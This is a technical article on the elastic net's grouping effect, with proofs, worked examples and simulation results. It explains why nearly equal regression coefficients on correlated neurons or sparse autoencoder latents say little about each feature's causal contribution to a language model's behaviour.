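# The grouping effect of penalised regression and the attribution of behaviour to correlated internal features

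## Correlated predictors and the internal features of an AI system

The elastic net is a method for fitting a linear model to data in which many predictors are correlated. Zou and Hastie introduced it in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (2005) with gene studies in mind. Data sets in these studies often have many thousands of genes but fewer than 100 samples, and genes on the same biological pathway can be highly correlated. The elastic net tends to give highly correlated predictors nearly equal coefficients, which Zou and Hastie called the grouping effect. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, work with similar data. They record thousands of internal quantities while a model processes text, many of which are correlated, and want to know which ones are associated with a behaviour such as refusing a request.

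### Linear regression with correlated columns

Linear regression predicts a response as a weighted sum of predictors. The design matrix X has one row for each of the n observations and one column for each of the p predictors. The vector y holds the n responses, and the vector β holds the p weights, or coefficients. Ordinary least squares picks the β that minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors, |y − Xβ|². If no column of X is a linear combination of the others, the solution is β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

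The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its predictor, so Zou and Hastie standardise the predictors before fitting. They shift and scale each column so that its entries sum to zero and their squares sum to one. They also centre the response, which removes the need for an intercept. The product xᵢᵀxⱼ of two columns then equals their sample correlation, ρ. Dividing a standardised coefficient by the original length of its centred column gives the coefficient on the raw scale.

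If two columns are identical, only the sum of their coefficients affects the predictions. The pairs (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (10, −7) therefore fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. Nearly identical columns cause a milder version of this problem. In a model with two standardised predictors and noise of variance σ², each least-squares coefficient has variance σ²/(1 − ρ²), while the average of the two has variance σ²/(2(1 + ρ)). At ρ = 0.99, the standard error is about 7.1σ for a single coefficient and about 0.5σ for the average.

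Tsao (2018), in *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, proved this for groups of any size. For q standardised predictors that are uncorrelated with the rest of the model, the variance of their average coefficient falls towards σ²/q² as their correlations approach 1. With orthogonal predictors it would be σ²/q, so correlation improves the estimate of the average. Tsao's example is an old textbook data set on the heat that cement gives off, with 13 observations and four ingredients. The ingredients form two correlated pairs, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.97 after Tsao flips some signs to make them positive. The four standardised coefficients were 31.6, −2.3, 27.5 and 8.4, with standard errors of 14.3, 15.8, 36.8 and 38.8. The pair averages were 14.7 and 17.9, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.6. Thirteen observations are enough to estimate the joint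 weight of each pair, but barely enough to narrow down how that weight is divided between its two members.

### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

A penalty on the coefficients settles that division by a rule that does not come from the data. The three common choices add different terms to the least-squares criterion:

- ridge: |y − Xβ|² + λ₂|β|²
- lasso: |y − Xβ|² + λ₁|β|₁
- elastic net: |y − Xβ|² + λ₂|β|² + λ₁|β|₁

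Here |β|² is the sum of the squares of the coefficients and |β|₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The researcher chooses the non-negative numbers λ₁ and λ₂, which set the strength of each penalty. The elastic net reduces to ridge when λ₁ = 0 and to the lasso when λ₂ = 0.

The effect of each penalty is easiest to see when the columns are uncorrelated, because each coefficient then has its own formula. Ridge divides the least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ₂. The lasso moves it towards zero by λ₁/2 and stops at zero. The elastic net does both. With least-squares coefficients of 3 and 0.8, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, ridge gives 1.5 and 0.4, the lasso gives 2 and 0, and the elastic net gives 1 and 0. Ridge keeps every predictor, while the other two methods drop some. The elastic net shrinks the nonzero coefficients twice, so Zou and Hastie called the minimiser of the criterion the "naïve" elastic net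 and multiplied it by 1 + λ₂ to get their final estimate. This rescaling brings the nonzero coefficient in the example back to 2 and never changes which predictors stay in the model.

When two columns are identical and their coefficients must sum to 3, the lasso has no unique solution, because the sum of absolute values is 3 for both (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). The sum of squares is 9 for (3, 0) but 4.5 for (1.5, 1.5), so adding any squared penalty, however small, forces an even split. When the columns are merely very similar, the lasso tends to keep one member of the group, and which one it keeps can be close to accidental. When the number of predictors p exceeds the number of observations n, it also keeps at most n predictors. Zou and Hastie considered both behaviours defects for a geneticist who wants the whole pathway. Their grouping theorem shows that the even split holds approximately for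 highly correlated columns.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder latents

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activations. An internal feature, in the broad sense, is any quantity inside the model that a researcher treats as a unit of analysis. The simplest is a single neuron, which gives one number per token. But neurons are awkward units because many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

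A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network whose purpose is to undo superposition. It takes in an activation vector a and computes

h = σ(W(a − b) + c), â = Dh + b,

where W, D, b and c are learned weights and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one latent, and there are usually several times as many latents as there are entries in a. Training makes the reconstruction â close to a while keeping most entries of h at zero, either through a penalty on |h|₁ or through a rule that keeps only the k largest entries (a TopK SAE). The columns of D are the atoms, and together they form the dictionary. For each token the SAE thus yields a short recipe, a few atoms in stated amounts. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active and infer a concept from them. Barez and colleagues reserve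 the word "feature" for structures that also have a causal role in the model's behaviour, and nothing in the training of an SAE guarantees that a latent has one.

Such features are often correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that features for concepts that occur together in data tend to be active together inside a network, and that many concepts are nested. For example, a feature for golden retrievers should be active only where a feature for dogs is active.

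### How a probe produces a design matrix

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's activations as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the term for linear classifiers that they fitted at every layer of a network without affecting the network's training. To probe a language model, a researcher collects n labelled texts, runs each one through the frozen model, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. Each text supplies one row of the design matrix X, and each neuron or latent supplies one column. With 2,000 texts and a layer of 768 neurons, X has 2,000 rows and 768 columns. An SAE with eight times as many latents as the layer has neurons gives 6,144 columns. There are then more columns than rows, so least squares has no unique solution and a penalty is needed. For yes-or-no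 labels, researchers often replace the squared error with the logistic loss, which suits probabilities, and keep the same penalty.

The response y can be a label from outside the model that records a fact about the text, such as whether it is in French or whether a statement is true. It can also record something the model did, such as whether it refused or what score it assigned to a particular next word.

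### Three questions under the name of attribution

An attribution is a statement about how a feature relates to a behaviour, and researchers use the word for answers to different questions. One such question is which features predict the label. A probe's coefficients address this directly, since each is the weight of one feature in a prediction that also uses all the others.

A model may not use the features that a probe can read from its activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a model that judges the sentiment of a text. A probe may succeed in predicting parts of speech from the model's activations even if part of speech plays no role in the sentiment judgement. Belinkov also reports an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which some linguistic property never varied, so that it could not help with the task. Probes could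 still learn to predict the property from the activations.

Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues, the researcher fits a linear probe with direction w for a property and subtracts from each activation vector its component along w. The researcher repeats both steps until linear probes can no longer predict the property, then measures how much worse the model does its original task. Elazar and colleagues found that removing properties that probes predicted well did not necessarily affect performance much. Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier reached a result more favourable to probing. They used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model's handling of subject–verb agreement improved. Probes can evidently find information that the model uses and information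 that it does not, with similar accuracy. Barez and colleagues note that redundant representations or alternative pathways can preserve the behaviour after removal, so an unchanged output does not prove that the model did not use the removed information. Correlated features are an obvious place to look for such redundancy.

How much each feature contributes depends on how contribution is measured. In a fitted linear model, the contribution of feature i to one prediction is its coefficient times its activation. In the AI system, it is the change in output when the researcher ablates the feature by setting it to zero or to its average. The two measures can differ. Using the AI system's own output as the response in the regression brings them closer, but a neuron with no path to that output can still predict it well if it rises and falls with a neuron that has one.

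### Activation correlation and coherence

Two features can also be similar in two different ways, and the difference decides which facts about them matter to a regression. Activation correlation is the correlation between their activations over a set of inputs. Coherence is the cosine of the angle between their atoms, the directions in which they write. (In signal processing, "mutual coherence" means the largest such cosine, in absolute value, within a whole dictionary.)

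The two are easy to confuse because an SAE involves a regression of its own. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) explain in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that, for a fixed dictionary D, the ideal latent activations for one token solve a lasso problem. In Zou and Hastie's form, without the bias term, the criterion is |a − Dh|² + λ₁|h|₁. The SAE's encoder approximates the solution in a single pass. This problem, called sparse coding, has the same algebra as a lasso probe, but each part represents something different.

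| | Probe | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| Response | a label or model output for each input | the activation vector of one token |
| One row | one input | one coordinate of the activation vector |
| One column | a feature's activations over all inputs | one dictionary atom |
| One coefficient | the feature's weight in the prediction | the latent's activation on that token |
| Similarity of two columns | activation correlation | coherence |

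In a probe, the latent activations are the columns of the design matrix, and they stay fixed during the fit. In sparse coding, the activations are the coefficients, and the dictionary atoms are the columns. The grouping theorem assumes fixed columns, so it does not apply to the training of an SAE, which learns its atoms as it trains.

Activation correlation and coherence can differ widely. Suppose two latents have activations (2, 0, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0) on four tokens, and atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their activation correlation is 1 and their coherence is 0. If the activations are instead (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0), and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the correlation is −0.33 and the coherence is 0.8. Individual neurons are an extreme case. Each neuron in a layer has its own coordinate axis, so the directions of any two are at right angles, however strongly their activations correlate.

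Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic test data for SAEs has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, and they control the overlap of the directions separately from the correlation of the firings. In networks that learn their own directions, the two may be linked, but the link varies with the setting, so the correlations cannot be inferred from the cosines between directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to store two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, and the network learned nearly orthogonal directions for the features within each set. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used word occurrences from internet text instead of idealised data. Their networks arranged features according to which ones were active together, so that the overlap between active features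 helped the reconstruction.

A decoder atom that points in the correct direction also does not guarantee that its latent will be active. In an SAE, the encoder weights determine when a latent fires, and the decoder determines only what the latent adds when it fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, describes correctly aligned atoms whose latents are almost never among the k largest.

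Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how often cosine similarity misses causal links between features in different layers. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they looked for cases where a feature already present in a token's activations and a feature added by the next layer's feed-forward block together predict a target feature. They then ablated the added feature. The target changed by at least two of its standard deviations in 38,125 of 262,735 candidate cases, or 14.5%. In 88.0% of these strong cases, neither source feature's atom had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target's atom. High cosines were still informative, since 70.2% of cases showed a strong effect when the added feature's atom had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target's. On the larger Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000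 top-ranked candidates, both cosines were below 0.7 in a smaller share of strong cases, 53.6%.

For an elastic-net probe, then, the relevant correlation is between columns of the probing data, and it can change with the choice of texts. Two latents that always fire together in a set of legal contracts may fire separately in a general corpus. The same kind of probe, fitted to that corpus, will then weight them differently, even though the SAE and its atoms have not changed.

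## The grouping theorem, its proof and its size in numbers

Zou and Hastie proved two results about the grouping effect, Lemma 2 for identical predictors and Theorem 1 for similar ones.

### Identical predictors

Lemma 2 applies to any method that minimises |y − Xβ|² + λJ(β), where λ is positive and J is a penalty on the coefficients. Suppose columns i and j of the design matrix X are identical.

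- If J is strictly convex, the two fitted coefficients are equal for every λ.
- If J is the lasso penalty |β|₁, the two coefficients never have opposite signs. Any other way of dividing their sum into two parts of the same sign fits equally well, so the lasso has no unique solution.

A strictly convex penalty is lower at the midpoint between two different sets of coefficients than its average at the two sets. Ridge and elastic-net penalties are strictly convex, but the lasso penalty is not. The first claim, that identical columns get equal coefficients under a strictly convex penalty, follows from this property. If a fit gives two identical columns unequal coefficients, replacing both coefficients with their average leaves the predictions unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the original fit was not the minimum.

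This argument also requires a penalty that treats the two coefficients alike, which is not stated in the lemma. This matters when researchers skip standardisation. For example, two latents with activations (2, 0, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0) are perfectly correlated but differ in scale. On the raw columns, a small ridge penalty gives the first latent twice the coefficient of the second. Since its activations are also twice as large, it supplies four fifths of the prediction. After standardisation the columns are identical, and each latent supplies half.

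The *Linear Models* documentation for the software library scikit-learn contains small examples of both parts of the lemma. A ridge fit to two identical columns returns the coefficients 0.345 and 0.345. A lasso fit to another pair of identical columns returns 0.6 and 0, although (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.6) would be equally good solutions. The library's standard lasso solver updates one coefficient at a time, by default in column order. If it starts from zero, it sets the first column's coefficient to 0.6 and the second stays at 0. Which of two identical neurons appears in the result then depends on how the researcher ordered the columns.

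### The bound for similar predictors

Theorem 1 assumes a centred response and standardised columns, so that each column has length 1 and xᵢᵀxⱼ is the correlation ρ. Let βᵢ and βⱼ be two coefficients fitted by the naïve elastic net, both nonzero and with the same sign. Then

|βᵢ − βⱼ| ≤ (|y|/λ₂) · √(2(1 − ρ)).

Here |y| is the Euclidean length of the response, the square root of its sum of squares. Zou and Hastie state the theorem with the sum of absolute values, |y|₁, instead, but their proof uses the Euclidean length. Their printed version is also true, though weaker, because |y|₁ is at least as large as |y|.

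The proof has five steps. It uses the residual r = y − Xβ, the difference between the response and the model's fitted values.

1. At the minimum, the derivative of the criterion with respect to each nonzero coefficient is zero. This gives two stationarity conditions:
 −2xᵢᵀr + λ₁ sgn(βᵢ) + 2λ₂βᵢ = 0
 −2xⱼᵀr + λ₁ sgn(βⱼ) + 2λ₂βⱼ = 0
2. Subtract one from the other. The signs are equal, so the λ₁ terms cancel, which leaves βᵢ − βⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀr/λ₂.
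3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀr| is at most |xᵢ − xⱼ| · |r|.
4. Both columns have length 1, so |xᵢ − xⱼ|² = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ).
5. The fitted coefficients do at least as well on the criterion as setting every coefficient to zero, which scores |y|². The penalties are never negative, so |r|² ≤ |y|².

Putting steps 3 to 5 into step 2 gives the theorem. For a negative correlation, the same proof works with −xⱼ in place of xⱼ, so predictors with a correlation close to −1 get coefficients of nearly equal size and opposite sign.

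The equation in step 2 is exact, and it explains the effect better than the final bound does. Two latents' coefficients differ only to the extent that the latents differ on inputs the model predicts badly. If the latents hardly differ, or if the prediction errors are unrelated to their differences, the coefficients must be close. A larger λ₂ then shrinks any remaining gap.

### Opposite signs and zero coefficients

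The same-sign condition is awkward in practice because it excludes every pair from which the elastic net has dropped a predictor. Zhou (2013) showed in *On grouping effect of elastic net* that the same bound holds when the signs differ.

A small change to the proof shows why. The absolute value has no derivative at zero, so the stationarity condition becomes xᵢᵀr = (λ₁/2)sᵢ + λ₂βᵢ. Here sᵢ is 1 for a positive coefficient, −1 for a negative one, and some number between −1 and 1 for a zero. Subtracting the two conditions gives

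λ₂(βᵢ − βⱼ) = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀr − (λ₁/2)(sᵢ − sⱼ).

The larger coefficient never has the smaller s, so the last term can only bring the coefficients closer together. When the signs are opposite, this term subtracts λ₁ from the right-hand side. The coefficients of two predictors therefore cannot have opposite signs if λ₁ is at least |y|√(2(1 − ρ)).

When βⱼ is zero, the bound limits the size of the coefficient that remains:

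|βᵢ| ≤ (|y|/λ₂) · √(2(1 − ρ)).

The elastic net can thus drop one member of a highly correlated pair only if the other has a small coefficient. With |y| = 1, λ₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.995, the limit on that coefficient is 0.1. If one predictor has a coefficient of 0.3, the other must also be in the model, which the lasso does not guarantee.

Zhou also tightened the estimate for models that fit the data well. This is possible because step 5 of the proof above replaces |r| with |y|. A model that explains 99% of the variance of y has a residual one tenth as long as y, so keeping |r| in the formula makes the bound ten times smaller.

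### A worked example with two predictors

Suppose two latents have activation correlation ρ = 0.95, and y is the score a language model gives to some next word, scaled to length 1. The latents' correlations with the score are x₁ᵀy = 0.80 and x₂ᵀy = 0.70, and λ₁ = 0.2.

The lasso keeps only the first latent, with a coefficient of 0.80 − λ₁/2 = 0.70. The product of the second latent with the residual is 0.70 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.035, which is below the threshold of λ₁/2 = 0.1 for entering the model. If a new sample of texts swapped the two latents' correlations with the score, the lasso would return (0, 0.70) instead of (0.70, 0).

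For the naïve elastic net, the stationarity conditions are

(1 + λ₂)β₁ + ρβ₂ = x₁ᵀy − λ₁/2
ρβ₁ + (1 + λ₂)β₂ = x₂ᵀy − λ₁/2.

Subtracting and adding them gives

β₁ − β₂ = (x₁ᵀy − x₂ᵀy)/(1 − ρ + λ₂)
β₁ + β₂ = (x₁ᵀy + x₂ᵀy − λ₁)/(1 + ρ + λ₂).

At λ₂ = 0.5, the coefficients differ by 0.1/0.55 = 0.182 and sum to 1.3/2.45 = 0.531, so they are 0.356 and 0.174. At λ₂ = 5, they are 0.103 and 0.084. The table compares these fits with least squares and the rescaled elastic net.

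| Fit | β₁ | β₂ | Gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.385 | −0.615 | 2.000 | none |
| Lasso | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | none |
| Naïve elastic net, λ₂ = 0.5 | 0.356 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.632 |
| Naïve elastic net, λ₂ = 5 | 0.103 | 0.084 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| Rescaled elastic net, λ₂ = 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.262 | 0.273 | 0.949 |
| Rescaled elastic net, λ₂ = 5 | 0.621 | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.379 |

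The squared penalty acts mainly on the difference between the two coefficients. This difference determines how the joint weight is divided between the predictors, and it is the quantity hardest to estimate when they are correlated. Raising λ₂ from 0 to 0.5 increases the denominator of the difference from 0.05 to 0.55, which makes the difference eleven times smaller. The denominator of the sum only increases from 1.95 to 2.45. The lasso penalty λ₁ does not appear in the formula for the difference as long as both coefficients are nonzero and have the same sign.

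The actual gaps are about a third of the bound because the bound covers the worst case, in which y points in the same direction as x₁ − x₂. The two correlations with y would then differ by √0.1 = 0.316, whereas here they differ by 0.1.

At λ₂ = 0.5, the bound of 0.632 is larger than either coefficient, so it does not rule out one of them being zero. At λ₂ = 5, the first coefficient of 0.103 exceeds the bound of 0.063, so the second predictor must be in the model.

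A small gap also has to be compared with the size of the coefficients. As λ₂ grows, the naïve gap shrinks towards zero, but so do both coefficients. Their ratio falls from 2.04 at λ₂ = 0.5 to 1.24 at λ₂ = 5, and approaches 0.70/0.60, or 1.17, in the limit. The ratio never reaches 1, however large the squared penalty, because the two predictors have different correlations with y.

### What the rescaling does

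Multiplying the naïve coefficients by 1 + λ₂ multiplies the gap and its bound by the same factor, so for the final elastic-net coefficients

|βᵢ − βⱼ| ≤ |y| · ((1 + λ₂)/λ₂) · √(2(1 − ρ)).

The fraction (1 + λ₂)/λ₂ is always above 1, so this bound stays above |y|√(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.316 in the example, however large λ₂ becomes. After rescaling, only a higher correlation can bring the bound on the gap close to zero.

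According to Zou and Hastie's second theorem, the rescaled method is a lasso in which every correlation between two different predictors is divided by 1 + λ₂. They call this decorrelation. At λ₂ = 0.5, the correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.63, and at λ₂ = 5 it becomes 0.16. Their proof adds p artificial observations to the data, one for each predictor, with a response of zero. Each has the value √λ₂ for its own predictor and zero for the others, which makes the columns less alike. The enlarged data set has n + p rows, so the elastic net can keep more than n predictors.

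As λ₂ becomes very large, the correlations between predictors stop affecting the coefficients. Each coefficient approaches the predictor's correlation with the response, multiplied by |y| and then shrunk by λ₁/2 as in the lasso. Zou and Hastie call this univariate soft thresholding. In the example, the coefficients approach 0.70 and 0.60. Two highly correlated predictors still get similar coefficients, because their correlations with the response must be similar.

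### The bound for probes

Software often uses other conventions for the loss and the columns, and these change the constants in the bound. The elastic net in scikit-learn minimises

(1/2n)|y − Xw|² + ακ|w|₁ + (α(1 − κ)/2)|w|²,

where α is the overall strength of the penalty and κ is the share that goes to its lasso part. (The documentation writes ρ for κ.) This version does not include the factor 1 + λ₂, so it is the naïve elastic net. If the columns have mean 0 and variance 1, as they do after the usual standardisation, the same five steps give

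|wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ sd(y) · √(2(1 − ρ)) / (α(1 − κ)),

where sd(y) is the standard deviation of the response. The number of observations cancels, and α(1 − κ) plays exactly the role of λ₂. Tomo (2024), in *A Note on Estimation Error Bound and Grouping Effect of Transfer Elastic Net*, gives an equivalent formula with an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, because the squared penalty there lacks the factor ½.

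This formula shows how correlated two features must be for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. The next table assumes that the response has standard deviation 1 and that the gap must be at most 0.1.

| λ₂ = α(1 − κ) | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99999 |
| 0.5 | 0.99875 |
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.875 |

The last row is less generous than it looks, because λ₂ = 5 also shrinks the coefficients heavily. Even a lone predictor that matched the response perfectly would get a coefficient of at most 1/6, so a gap of 0.1 would not be small. For weak penalties, the theorem constrains only features that are nearly copies of each other. The coefficients may well be closer together than the bound requires, as in the two-predictor example, but that depends on the data.

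Most probes predict a yes-or-no label with the logistic loss. Wang, Zhu and Zou, in *The Doubly Regularized Support Vector Machine*, extended the grouping theorem to classifiers. Their theorem covers any loss that changes by at most M when the model's score changes by 1, and it has no condition on signs. If the loss is summed over the n observations and the squared penalty is (λ₂/2)|β|², then

|βᵢ − βⱼ| ≤ (M/λ₂) · Σₘ |xₘᵢ − xₘⱼ|,

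where m runs over the observations. For the logistic loss, M = 1. Wang and colleagues point out that the result holds for every λ₁, including zero, so the grouping effect comes from the squared penalty alone.

Han, Modisette and colleagues (2026) derive the logistic case step by step in *Empirical-Bayes Elastic-Net Computation for Exponential Random Graph Models*, closely following the earlier proof. The residual for each observation is the label, 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability. Subtracting the stationarity conditions for two coefficients of the same sign again removes the λ₁ terms. No residual exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns limits the gap between the coefficients.

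For a probe with unit-variance columns, an averaged logistic loss and the penalty (λ₂/2)|β|², the bound simplifies to

|βᵢ − βⱼ| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂.

The bound is smaller for probes that fit well. If the root mean square of the residuals is e, the right-hand side can be multiplied by e, so a probe with e = 0.2 has a bound one fifth as large.

The strength of the penalty at a given λ₂ depends heavily on whether the loss is a sum or an average. With 2,000 texts, λ₂ = 1 on a summed loss is the same penalty as λ₂ = 0.0005 on an averaged one. For two latents with a correlation of 0.95, the bound is then about 632, which is far too large to be informative. Readers can therefore infer little about grouping from a reported λ₂ unless the researcher also states the loss and the scaling of the columns.

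Researchers sometimes give the two classes different weights, for example when refusals are rare in the data. *Sparse Learning and Class Probability Estimation with Weighted Support Vector Machines* (2023) states a version of the theorem for weighted classes. This version multiplies the differences between two columns by 1 − π on positive examples and by π on negative ones, where π, between 0 and 1, sets the weights. Two latents that differ mainly on the heavily weighted class can therefore have a larger gap between their coefficients.

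### Evidence from simulations and data

Zou and Hastie illustrated the effect with two hidden factors, Z₁ and Z₂, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 20. The response was Z₁ + 0.1Z₂ plus noise of variance 1. The only predictors in the regression were six copies of the factors, each with added noise of variance 1/16: x₁, x₂ and x₃ were copies of Z₁, −Z₁ and Z₁, and x₄, x₅ and x₆ were copies of Z₂, −Z₂ and Z₂. Correlations were close to 1 in absolute value within each group and close to zero between the groups.

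With 100 observations, the lasso coefficients changed erratically as the penalty varied and did not reveal the two groups. The elastic net with λ₂ = 0.5 gave smooth coefficient paths, in which x₁, x₂ and x₃ formed an important group and the other three formed a trivial one. The response depends directly on the hidden factors and not on any of the six copies, so the grouping gives no evidence of how much each copy contributes separately.

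The bound is of some use in this example. The setup implies a correlation of about 0.998 within each group and a response of length about 59, so at λ₂ = 0.5 the naïve coefficients of the first group can differ in magnitude by at most about 7. With λ₁ close to zero, each has a magnitude of about 16.

Zou and Hastie also ran four larger simulations, each with 50 data sets. They fitted the models on a training set, chose the penalties on a validation set and measured the error on a test set. The fourth simulation, designed around groups, had 40 predictors and 50 training observations. Fifteen predictors had a true coefficient of 3 and formed three groups of five. The predictors in each group were noisy copies of one hidden factor. The other 25 predictors were irrelevant. The table gives the median squared error of each method.

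| Simulation | Lasso | Elastic net | Ridge | Naïve elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 8 predictors, 3 relevant | 3.06 | 2.51 | 4.49 | 5.70 |
| 2: 8 predictors, all relevant | 3.87 | 3.16 | 2.84 | 2.73 |
| 3: 40 predictors, 20 relevant | 65.0 | 56.6 | 39.5 | 41.0 |
| 4: 40 predictors, 15 relevant in three groups | 46.6 | 34.5 | 64.5 | 45.9 |

In the fourth simulation, where the relevant predictors were grouped, the median error of the elastic net was about a quarter lower than that of the lasso. The lasso kept a median of 11 predictors and the elastic net 16, close to the true number of 15, but these counts do not show how many of the 16 were among the 15 relevant predictors. The elastic net beat the lasso in all four simulations, but ridge did better than both in the second and third, where at least half of the predictors were relevant. Without rescaling, the elastic net was hardly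 more accurate than the lasso in the fourth simulation, even though this naïve version satisfies the tighter bound.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a classification example with 60 observations and 30 predictors. Only five predictors were relevant, and each pair of them had a correlation of 0.8. A support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, missed some of the five when it had only the lasso penalty. With both penalties, it selected all five and gave them similar coefficients.

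A recent simulation by Han and colleagues illustrates how large a gap can remain. They modelled which ties form in a network of 50 nodes, using two node characteristics with a correlation of 0.95 and the same true coefficient, 0.65. Over 50 simulated networks, the average gap between the two estimates was 0.52 with their elastic-net method, four fifths of the true coefficient, and 0.99 with a lasso method. The elastic-net method reported both characteristics as active in 84% of the networks, against 68% for the lasso method. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the methods also differed in their priors, sampling procedures and tuning. A ridge method, which should also group, had a gap of 0.89.

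Zou and Hastie chose λ₂ by cross-validation on two real data sets and got very different values. For 97 prostate cancer patients with eight clinical measures, they got λ₂ = 1000, which makes the elastic net practically univariate soft thresholding. Its test error was 0.381, compared with 0.499 for the lasso. For a leukaemia data set with 7,129 genes, they got λ₂ = 0.01. The fitted model kept 45 genes, whereas the lasso could have kept at most 38, the number of training samples. It classified all 34 test samples correctly.

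At such a small λ₂, however, the theorem guaranteed almost nothing about the genes' coefficients. The response was a 0–1 label for 27 patients with one type of leukaemia and 11 with the other, so its length after centring was about 2.8. For two genes with a correlation of 0.99, the bound on the difference between their coefficients is about 40, while all the coefficients that Zou and Hastie plotted were smaller than 1. Cross-validation selects the penalty that predicts best, which can be far too weak for the bound to usefully limit that difference.

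## What similar coefficients say about each feature's contribution

Nearly equal coefficients on two correlated features are not evidence that the features contribute nearly equally to a behaviour. The grouping theorem holds whether both features drive the behaviour, only one does, or they work against each other. Its proof uses the columns of the design matrix, the penalty and the length of the response, without any assumption about how the response was produced.

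The example below uses two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95 and varies only the response. Each response has length 1 and contains no noise, so least squares recovers the true coefficients exactly. The lasso uses λ₁ = 0.2. The naïve elastic net uses λ₂ = 0.5 and λ₁ = 0, which leaves only its ridge penalty.

| Response | True coefficients | Lasso | Naïve elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
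| y = x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.900, 0 | 0.443, 0.353 |
| y = x₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 0.900 | 0.353, 0.443 |
| y proportional to x₁ + x₂ | 0.506, 0.506 | 0.455, 0.455 | 0.403, 0.403 |
| y proportional to x₁ − x₂ | 3.162, −3.162 | 1.162, −1.162 | 0.287, −0.287 |

### An idle feature

Suppose y is a score that an AI system computes from the first feature alone, as in the first row. The second feature has no path to the score, so ablating it would not change the score. The elastic net still gives it a coefficient of 0.353, which is 44% of the total of 0.796. The two coefficients differ by 0.091, well within the theorem's bound of 0.632.

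A stronger squared penalty makes the attribution worse. The idle feature's share rises from 24% at λ₂ = 0.05 to 48% at λ₂ = 5. It approaches 0.95/1.95, or about 49%, as λ₂ grows. Rescaling does not change these shares.

The lasso gets this case right, but only narrowly. It first selects the feature with the higher correlation with the score, and the two correlations are 1 and 0.95. If noise in a sample shifts them to 0.95 and 1, the lasso returns coefficients of (0, 0.9) and attributes the score entirely to the idle feature.

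How often this error occurs depends on the sample size n and the correlation ρ. If the noise is normally distributed and has the same variance as the signal, the idle feature has the higher correlation with the response with probability Φ(−√(n(1 − ρ)/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 100 texts, this probability is about 6% at ρ = 0.95, 24% at ρ = 0.99 and 41% at ρ = 0.999, so the lasso's first choice between near-copies is not much better than chance.

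### Opposed features

In the last row of the table, the response depends on the difference between the two features. This can happen when one concept contains another. For example, if almost every dog in a set of texts is a golden retriever, a latent for dogs and a latent for golden retrievers are highly correlated, and their difference is active on the other breeds.

The elastic net recovers little of this signal because it shrinks the coefficients from ±3.162 to ±0.287. The fitted values are only 9% of the response, compared with 80% when the response depends on the sum of the features.

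Both figures follow from the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which for two standardised features is the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), which raises both coefficients together, and (1, −1), which raises one and lowers the other. The eigenvalues are 1 + ρ = 1.95 and 1 − ρ = 0.05. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares solution by d/(d + λ₂) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue d:

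- along the sum: 1.95/2.45 = 0.80
- along the difference: 0.05/0.55 = 0.09

The eigenvalue measures how much the predictions change when the coefficients move a given distance in that direction. Because x₁ and x₂ are so alike, x₁ − x₂ is short, and producing a response of length 1 from it takes large coefficients. The squares of the true coefficients sum to 20 in the last row and to 0.51 in the row above, so the squared penalty is much larger for the difference.

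Rescaling does not fix this. It raises the 80% for the shared signal to 119%, which is too high, and the 9% for the difference to only 14%. Adding a lasso penalty makes the problem worse, because once λ₁ reaches 0.32, the lasso and the elastic net each drop both features, even though the two together predict the response perfectly.

### A group's total and its division

Least squares estimates the sum of the coefficients of two correlated features much more precisely than their difference, because the variances of the two estimates are inversely proportional to the same eigenvalues, 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ respectively. At ρ = 0.95, a researcher would need 39 times as many texts to estimate the difference as precisely as the sum.

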